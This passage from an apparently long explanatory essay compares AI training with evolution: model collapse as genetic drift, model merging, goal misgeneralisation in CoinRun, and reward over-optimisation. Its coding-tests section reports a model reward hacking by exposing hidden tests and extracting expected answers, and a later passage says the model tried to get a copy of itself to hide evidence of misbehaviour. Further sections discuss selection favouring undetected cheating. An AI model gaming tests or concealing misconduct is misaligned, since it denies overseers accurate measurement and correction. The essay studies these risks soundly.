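Inbreeding alone changes how variants are paired without changing how common they are, so its effects can disappear in a single generation if relatives stop having children together. Genetic drift removes variants. The two are easy to confuse because both happen in small, isolated populations. A language model has only one copy of each weight, with no second copy to mask a harmful one, so nothing in it corresponds to a recessive disease. Under the inbreeding analogy, a model should develop hidden defects,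 while under the drift analogy it should lose rare knowledge and become more uniform.

### Real data as immigration

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) takes the comparison with population genetics furthest. It is a single-author preprint by a biologist at Imperial College London. He directed AI models that wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced the first draft.

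He represents knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency. To produce a new generation, the simulation draws n items from the parent model's distribution, adds m items from the real data, and sets the child's frequencies to those in the combined sample. The real data act like immigrants from a large population that never changes. Without them, diversity eventually falls to zero. With them, it settles at

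H_eq = H* · m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. If real samples are a small minority, this is close to

H_eq ≈ H* · 2m / (2m + 1)

One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, regardless of n.

The size of the training set makes no difference, and we can see why by tracing two items back through earlier generations. If each generation trains on n items, m of them real, then at each step back there is a chance of about 1/n that both items came from the same parent item, which makes them identical. There is a chance of about 2m/n that one of them was a real sample, which makes them independent. Reaching a real sample is therefore 2m times as likely as reaching a shared parent, whatever n is. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to stop small populations from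 losing too much of their variety.

The formula gives the level at which diversity eventually settles. With two million items and ten real samples a generation, settling takes on the order of 100,000 generations. Over the first hundred generations, diversity would barely fall even without any real data, because the sample is so large.

H also mostly reflects common items. If 100 equally common items dwindle to 20, four fifths are gone, but H falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. An overall diversity of 95% therefore doesn't mean that a model has kept 95% of its knowledge.

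To protect one rare item, Gilestro uses a separate calculation. If an item makes up a share p of the real data, the chance that at least one copy appears among m real samples is about

1 − e^(−mp)

A fact that appears in one document in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000 real documents. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 documents. The training data should therefore include at least about 1/p real documents, where p is the fraction of documents containing the rarest item that matters. More would be preferable, since the child model may not learn an item that appears only once.

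Choosing relevant real data helps a great deal. In one simulation with 1,000 items in ten topics, drawing all the real data from one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount across all ten preserved 7%. A hospital that wants a model to keep its knowledge of rare diseases should therefore save medical records rather than a random sample of the web.

### Networks that don't copy exactly

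Gilestro also tested image generators on handwritten digits. He sorted the digits into thirty kinds, by number and by thickness of stroke, and made some kinds rare. He trained a network to draw them, then trained each new network only on the previous one's drawings. Within fifteen generations, the networks drew only one kind, a blurred shape. When about 10% of each generation's training data was real, all thirty kinds survived.

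In the simulation, 5% real data was enough to keep 95% of the diversity. The image network needed more because it "sharpened" its data, producing common digits even more often than they appeared in training. It therefore collapsed faster than expected from drift. Two networks that generated sequences did the opposite, smoothing their data by giving some probability to sequences they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly but kept producing spurious sequences. Counting the kinds of output that survive can make such a network look better than it is, because it may still produce every kind but in badly wrong proportions.

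Gilestro could reproduce both effects by adding one adjustable number to the copying step, and he describes a real network as drift plus a measurable bias. That addition affects the rule about counting real samples, however. Sharpening acts like selection against rare items, and selection doesn't get weaker as a population grows. Suppose that each retraining cuts a rare item's frequency by 10%, and that a share g of the training data is real. The item settles at a fraction

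g / (1 − 0.9(1 − g))

of its true frequency. Ten real samples in a training set of 200 keep it at 34% of that frequency, but ten in a set of two million keep it at only 0.005%. When there is a bias to counteract, the share of real data matters after all.

To support counting real samples rather than measuring their proportion, Gilestro cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which the number predicted collapse better. Real data also helped in the networks he trained, but he derived the exact rule from the simulation. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It reports earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, whereas larger samples should slow collapse if drift is the only cause.

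### Combining models

Developers also make new models by merging existing ones, often by averaging their weights. Gilestro compares this to sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful genetic variants that arose in different individuals. He trained three specialists from the same base model, one each on list puzzles, text puzzles and arithmetic. On fairly easy tasks, merged models with 500 million parameters got 65% right, compared with 59% for the best specialist.

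Averaging several models dilutes whatever only one of them has learned, whereas a child inherits each gene whole. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the problem of dilution against Darwin, who had no good theory of heredity. If offspring were blends of their parents, a rare advantage would be halved at every cross, leaving 1/32 of it after five. Mendel's discovery that traits pass on in discrete units solved the problem for biology, but averaged weights still have it. On harder tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter base model, averaging got 41% right, no more than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one got 50%.

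The longest experiment followed three lines of language models for six generations. In each generation, every line learned a new skill and practised examples of its old ones (replay). In lines that had to merge with another line from the same generation every time, accuracy over all six skills rose to 65% and then fell to 27%. Accuracy reached 80% in lines that never merged, and ended at 66% in lines that merged with an ancestor from three generations earlier.

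Gilestro also let some lines skip a merge if it made the model worse. These lines reached 79%. Genetic theory suggested that they should skip more merges as their partners had less to add, because mixing genes is of little use when the other parent adds nothing new. The share of merges skipped did rise in the original experiment, from 44% to 100%. But it also rose when he reordered the lessons so that partners had the most to add to each other in the middle of the experiment. After controlling for generation number, he found no relation between skipped merges and how much a partner had to add. Merging for the first few generations and then stopping worked just as well, so the results don't support the genetic explanation.

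Another possible cause was that the lines learned conflicting conventions, such as answering one two-choice question with "yes" or "no" and another with "1" or "2". In separate tests, models that had learned opposite conventions for the same questions merged badly, while models trained for longer on unrelated tasks merged well. However, teaching the conflicting skills earlier or later didn't change when the collapse began. The timing seems to depend on how long the models had been training or how many skills they had learned, but the experiment couldn't separate these because both increased with every generation.

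### Do new data replace old data?

The main objection to predictions of collapse is that the old web remains available for training after a new model appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two chains of models. In one, each model trained only on the previous model's output. In the other, each model trained on the original data plus the output of all earlier models. They used small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, and simple children's stories. The error rose with each generation when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, but the comparison only required a fixed starting dataset.

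Linear regression makes the difference easy to calculate. Let each model fit d numbers to T examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the answers, and let its predictions plus fresh noise become new training data. After n models in the chain, the expected error is

replacing: [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · n

accumulating: [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

When each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set on arrival. Its noise therefore has 1/i of its usual effect on the fitted numbers and 1/i² of its usual effect on the squared error. Summed over all batches, the effect on the squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the usual effect of one batch.

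| Models in the chain | Error when data are replaced | Error when data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The table gives errors relative to the first model's. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* confirms that accumulation helps in three other settings, including fine-tuned language models.

Part of the benefit might come from training on more data. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on ever larger sets of purely generated stories. These models still got worse, but more slowly, as we would expect from drift. A population that starts at 100 and grows by 100 each generation still has about 95% of its diversity after 100 generations, compared with 37% if it stays at 100, though the losses never quite stop. Keeping the original data enlarges the sample and also continues to supply items that a generated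 batch has missed. In the experiments, the error from replacing data rose faster when the models favoured their most likely words, which fits the idea that bias speeds up collapse.

Keeping old data is not enough if developers stop training on it. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated models that trained only on output from the last few generations. Including more generations delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it. When each model instead trained on a fixed-size sample of all earlier data, including the real data, the models got somewhat worse over successive generations and then levelled off.

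Models can also lose detail when their error levels off. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later models still drew both men and women but apparently no longer drew details such as glasses. Gilestro cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that if even a small fixed share of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set may not bring a model up to the level of one trained only on real data.

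Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and argues that popular accounts have oversimplified the threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including error that grows without limit, variety that falls towards zero, smaller gains from adding data, and the loss of particular kinds of content. Accumulation prevents unlimited error growth in the regression example. The face model that stopped drawing glasses would still count as collapsed if collapse means losing particular kinds of content.

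An archive preserves only what people had written by the time it was made. A copy of the web from 2021 can preserve knowledge of medieval churches but not of a disease discovered in 2025. For recent subjects, developers need a continuing supply of new material from people or measurements.

### Checking generated data

Developers do not normally train on everything a model produces. They can filter the output by running generated programs, checking mathematical answers, or having people choose the better of two replies. Gilestro calls this selection, and it explains how a model can benefit from synthetic data. He notes that in documented cases, more than 98% of the data used to turn a language model into an assistant was synthetic.

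A check can only preserve the properties it tests for. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a type of problem and uses one 99% of the time. A program that checks answers will accept both, so it does nothing to stop the rarer method from drifting out of the data. If no generated answer uses the rarer method, checking can't bring it back. A developer who wants to keep it must also select for variety or add real examples.

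The check must also rely on something other than the models' own judgments. In one of Gilestro's simulations, agents that scored each other by agreement settled on a poor answer with high confidence. He acknowledges that this result follows from the scoring rule he chose, but the same could happen if a company used one model to grade the output of a closely related model.

Synthetic data from a stable source may be safe without any such check. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In this analysis, a model that learns only from stable sources doesn't collapse, even if all its training data are synthetic. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source to learn from. A small model trained once on the output of a large, fixed one is therefore less likely to collapse than a group of models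 that keep retraining on each other.

### The web and the models in use

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, and is corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

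The growth was uneven. The share was 11.6% among the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked, which were mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer could therefore reduce the AI text in its training data by favouring heavily linked sites, but this might also discard the rare local knowledge that drift puts most at risk.

These figures look more like accumulation than replacement, since about three quarters of the pages had no AI text. They don't measure model quality, and they count pages that a person wrote and an AI system polished along with pages that nobody checked. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes a higher figure in circulation, that up to 74% of newly indexed pages may contain AI text, as a projection. That figure also covers new pages rather than the whole web.

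Whether collapse has affected models in use is much less clear. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative industries, calls the published evidence on recent releases "mixed", but that is a judgement rather than a measurement. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and they usually change a model's size, design and training together, so outsiders can't tell what caused a particular weakness. Rising test scores would not rule out early collapse, because most tests cover common skills and collapse removes rare knowledge first.

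In a fairer test, researchers would train two identical models on equal amounts of text, one on recent web pages and the other on the same pages with the AI-written ones replaced by human writing on the same subjects. Researchers could then compare them on facts that appear in only a few documents. They would have to repeat this over several generations, because a small loss in one generation doesn't show whether the losses will add up or level off.

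## Evolved drives and trained goals

Natural selection favours traits only for their benefits in the conditions where animals actually live. When those conditions change, a preference that used to help an animal can start to harm it, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. Some researchers use mismatch to argue that an AI system trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another.

### Supernormal stimuli

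In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues offered nesting birds a choice between real eggs and fakes. An oystercatcher, a shorebird, would try to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of its own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli, because animals respond to them more strongly than to the real thing.

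Preferring larger eggs does an oystercatcher no harm as long as all the eggs in its nest are oystercatcher eggs. No natural egg is big enough for this preference to cause a mistake, so natural selection has had nothing to correct.

In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. The females are large, brown and shiny with a dimpled surface. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. The males ignored a wine bottle of a different brown. They stayed on the beer bottles in the hot sun, where ants attacked one male. Males could reliably find females by colour and texture until people started leaving bottles by the road.

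A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to fruit and honey, but where sugar is cheap it leads to tooth decay and obesity. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Contraception lets people have sex without having children.

### The argument about AI

The argument from these cases to AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms with high fitness.
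2. Those organisms do not pursue fitness itself. They pursue proxies, such as sweetness, that went along with fitness where they evolved.
3. Conditions changed, and some proxies no longer went along with fitness.
4. The organisms kept pursuing the proxies, so their behaviour departed from fitness.
5. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because it favours systems that behave well in training, whatever they are aiming at.
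6. Training a system on a goal may therefore produce one that pursues a proxy, and nobody may notice until conditions change.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) traces public discussion of the idea back to at least 2016. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or designs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimiser. If the network it trains is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". In the paper's comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. A plant is not an optimiser,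 because it only follows responses that evolution has already selected.

If the network chooses the best behaviour by its own objective, training solves

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the behaviour they produce. O_base is the score the developers chose, and O_mesa is the objective inside the network. The first expression depends on O_mesa only through behaviour, so any two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score. Suppose a system learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives of reaching doors and reaching red things will do equally well there, but not in a building with blue doors and red chairs.

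Hubinger and colleagues also explain why a proxy might have an advantage. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply avoids pain doesn't need to make that calculation. With a proxy, the base optimiser has in effect done the calculation beforehand, which should save the most effort in complicated environments.

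The paper notes a difference between evolution and gradient descent that weakens premise 5. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's connections, which number at least a hundred trillion. This limit favours compact designs, and a general ability to search for good actions may be a compact way to produce complex behaviour. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks this particular pressure.

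### Goal misgeneralisation in simple games

Langosco and colleagues tested the prediction in CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put it in random places, the network still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

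They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A system that simply failed would blunder into the enemies. To make the distinction precise, they compared two explanations of a path τ through the game. One explanation, with probability p_agt(τ), is that something was heading for a goal. The other, with probability p_dev(τ), is that the system was following a fixed set of responses without one. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and

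p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The comparison gave the right answers on a small grid where they could calculate both probabilities. Neither calculation is feasible for a large network.

CoinRun scores are hard to interpret because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the network had partly learned the intended goal.

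The other games show how varied the proxies can be. One network trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another trained in mazes where the target was a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the network was rewarded for opening chests with keys, and chests were twice as common as keys. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the network went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless. It occasionally tried to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

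More varied training reduced the problem. When just 2% of CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for a network to handle coins placed anywhere. The maze network needed more variety, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese had varied over quite a large area. Developers can add the right variety only if they have thought of the proxy, which is easy for a coin and harder for a goal like honesty.

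These networks may not contain anything like a mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require one, and a network that had only learned to press "right" and jump would behave much the same. The failure resembles the shortcuts that the X-ray classifiers learned, except that here the shortcut determines where a capable system goes.

### Reward over-optimisation

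In CoinRun, the network learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, but the reward itself can also be wrong. For most tasks that people want from a chatbot, no program can calculate how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, just as sweetness is a proxy for energy in food.

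Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is heavily optimized for such a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

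The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They expressed its strength as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, which for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They defined d as the square root of this number. The gold score then followed the curve

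R(d) = d(α − βd)

with R = 0 for the original model. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so true reward peaks where this is zero:

d = α/(2β)

At the peak, R = α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, all the improvement has gone, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than the original ones. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

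| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it held up well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise sooner.

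They distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, true reward rises on average half as much as the proxy. Since it still rises, noise of this kind can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, answers unlike any the proxy trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may score an absurdly long one highest. The oystercatcher makes a similar mistake when it chooses the giant egg. The biological comparison suggests a peak somewhere, but the equation came entirely from measurements.

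The gold model only imitates human judgement, and the experiment leaves out any error in that imitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found the same basic result, over-optimisation, in methods that learn from human choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate it and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proposed a different formula, in which performance grows roughly as

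√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings nothing more. Raising that limit is expensive. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which improves performance by only about 41%.

### Cheating on coding tests

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found so much reward hacking by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates this with software tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to a day. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task,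 GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

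METR considers none of these figures robust. The first is close to the result for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it thinks the wording of its instructions can affect the rate.

This is good evidence that a highly capable model can aim to pass the test rather than do the task, but it doesn't show how the model came to do so. Earlier training may have rewarded similar cheating, which would be a faulty reward. Or the model may have learned a general aim of passing tests, which led to honest work in training, as running right led to the coin. That would be goal misgeneralisation, which calls for a different remedy.

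### Pope's objections

None of these experiments used biology, so they don't settle whether evolution is good evidence about AI. Quintin Pope, who disputes evolutionary forecasts in general, has several objections to premise 5.

The first difference is that evolution shapes behaviour indirectly. Genes shape the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and the brain then learns for decades with no further intervention from evolution. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. Pope adds in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for pursuing it. Developers can reward the behaviour they want, and a language model's training data at least describes most of the things they value.

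This difference is important, but AI training often has an intermediate stage too. In RLHF, the reward model stands between human judgement and the chatbot, much as the taste for sugar stands between fitness and what a person learns to eat. CoinRun training similarly used a "critic" that estimates future reward and guides the part that acts. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with or without a coin. But when they made the wall passable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the critic and the acting part had learned different proxies.

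Developers can correct their intermediate stage far sooner than evolution can. If they collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model k times along the way, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final true reward rises by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Evolution has had only a few generations to respond to cheap sugar.

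Pope also objects that modern people have not gone through a change of conditions like the one in CoinRun, where researchers trained a network, stopped training it and then moved the coin. Modern people's brains did not train on the savannah. Each brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are the products of separate training runs. A person likes ice cream because eating it triggered reward, and Pope's lesson for developers is not to reward an AI system for things they don't want it to do. The objection works well for ice cream but less well for jewel beetles, whose choice of mate probably owes little to learning. The beetle is therefore the better analogy for a network with fixed weights.

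Pope's advice is also hard to follow because a developer can withhold reward only from cheating that someone notices, and a program that secretly reads the answers may pass every test. One commenter asked where Pope would find a system that ate ice cream, recognised the reward as a mistake and overrode it.

Pope's remaining objection is to the expectation that AI will repeat the sudden rise in human ability over the past tens of thousands of years. He estimates that a brain makes at least two small learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, until human culture began to preserve some of what people learned. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic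 change. Pope argues that this explains the jump, and that AI development can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because developers already put most of their computing into training a single large model.

One reply is that human ability jumped again much later, once many culturally modern people were in contact, which might mean that the cause lies in intelligence more generally. That is possible, but the later jump would also be expected if culture accumulates faster among more people. Another commenter suggested that long chains of reasoning now give AI systems an inner process that does a lot of work with little supervision. But a model with fixed weights doesn't keep what it works out in one chain for the next unless somebody saves it or trains the model on it.

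Pope thinks AI systems could still cause rapid progress by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but that evolution provides no evidence about either. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible.

### What one example can prove

Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't depend on a close match. Hubinger and colleagues warn that their analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny and describe it as "to some extent, an existence proof".

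One case is enough to refute the claim that a system trained on a goal must come to pursue it, but it can't show how often training will go wrong. Evolution is no longer needed as the counterexample, because a neural network trained by gradient descent in CoinRun also came to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Evolution can still add an example involving a much more intelligent system.

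Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once its circumstances change. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception and the peacock's tail would all have been very hard to foresee. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is an analogy without evidence, and that the book offers no theory that data could refute. A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* complains that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

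The CoinRun result partly supports both sides. In levels like those in training, the network did what the developers wanted. In other levels it didn't, but anyone who had noticed that the coin was always on the right in training could have guessed what might happen. Misgeneralisation alone therefore doesn't imply unpredictability, which becomes more plausible when a system has trained on so many tasks that nobody can list the coincidences in them.

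### Whether evolution failed with humans

Premise 4 also has critics. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans, who number more than eight billion, are a great success by the standard of evolutionary fitness. It reasons that if intelligent species usually turned against fitness, we might expect to find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant civilisations whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. *Biomimetic alignment* asks more generally whether evolution has solved a biological version of the alignment problem, in which case AI researchers might learn from the solution.

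The missing ruins are weak evidence, because few species, perhaps only ours, have been intelligent enough to provide a test. Better evidence is the human population, which has more than doubled since the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. But falling death rates account for much of that growth, and birth rates have dropped in most countries since then. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman in 2023, while a stable population needs about 2.1. At South Korea's rate, each generation is about a third of the size of the one before.

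Many people want children for their own sake, make great sacrifices for them and use contraception to decide when to have them, so its use doesn't show that people are indifferent to their descendants. Selection also continues. If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, that trait will tend to become more common wherever contraception makes having children a choice. Evolution's proxies seem to have worked well for a very long time and then partly failed within a century.

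"Failure" may also be the wrong word, since evolution has no intentions. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because the argument requires only a difference between what the process selected for and what the resulting creatures want, but it does affect how bad that difference is. Having few children suits many of the people who choose it. If an AI system departed from its developers' goal in the same way, the developers would suffer the consequences.

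### Selection among AI systems

A separate evolutionary argument concerns competition between AI systems rather than the training of any one of them. It goes back at least to Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. Dan Hendrycks gave it a modern form in 2023. AI systems differ from one another, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some get copied and used more than others, so they meet the basic conditions for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

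This argument would apply even if every network learned the goal its developers intended, because competition could still reward developers who asked for ruthless systems.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that the same basic conditions hold for dogs, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs would reproduce. A dog that bit its owner often left no more offspring. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no one with foresight is choosing. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that apply only to blind selection.

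They also list ways in which AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Developers borrow ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent mix. New designs often differ greatly from old ones, whereas most genetic changes are small. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean only that people control reproduction, so it doesn't guarantee safety. Some dog breeders have selected for aggression, and an army might do the same with AI systems. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could make them dangerously selfish.

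One counter-argument is that market competition can produce results that no participant wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial or national rivalry. Airlines had good reason to care about safety, since the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But a plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually find the cause. AI systems have many more uses and ways to fail, and their developers understand them less well. Boudry and Friederich accept these differences but deny that the differences favour selfishness, since breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

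Breeders have also produced traits they didn't want. The usual practice with laying hens was to breed from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, which can favour birds that do well by bullying their cagemates. In the 1990s William Muir instead selected whole cages of hens by their total performance. The share of hens dying each year fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Both methods were meant to produce more eggs, but the choice of measure affected how the hens treated one another. If a company selects AI agents by how much each one earns, it may similarly favour agents that profit at the expense of others, even if nobody intends it.

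Another counter-argument is that an intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, with developers never managing to reverse the trend. Their first point holds against Hendrycks's argument, but goal misgeneralisation could give a system an unwanted aim without natural selection.

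Selection can also favour concealment without any planning by the system. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, nine cheat in obvious ways and one cheats in a way that no test detects. If the developers discard all the models they catch, only one of the remaining 91 cheats. That is a large improvement, but repeating the same tests can't remove the last one. Breeding new models from the survivors could also make hidden cheating more common if it raises a model's score.

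METR similarly says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require much deeper access to a company's internal systems than outside testers usually get before a release. METR was fairly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, because such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. But in some incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

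## Immunity and infection: vaccines, false alarms and inherited traits

An immune system has to detect pathogens it has never encountered without attacking the body's own cells. Developers have a similar problem when they screen a model's inputs or training data, because nobody can list every harmful example in advance. In the 1990s, some computer scientists tried to copy the immune system's method.

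T cells, a kind of white blood cell, use receptors on their surfaces to recognise other molecules. Each developing T cell builds its receptor by joining pieces of genes partly at random. This produces many millions of different receptors, so almost any microbe will match some of them, but others bind to the body's own proteins. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ above the heart, where other cells display fragments of proteins from all over the body. A T cell that binds strongly to one of these fragments usually dies. Because of this process, called negative selection, anything the surviving cells bind to strongly is probably foreign.

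Some dangerous cells escape, but regulatory T cells restrain many of them. Before its first attack, a T cell also generally needs a second signal, which other cells provide when they detect signs of infection or damage.

### Detectors made at random

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Stephanie Forrest, Alan Perelson and colleagues used negative selection to notice changes in computer files, such as those made by a virus. Their algorithm has four steps:

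1. Cut the files into short strings of equal length. These are the "self".
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
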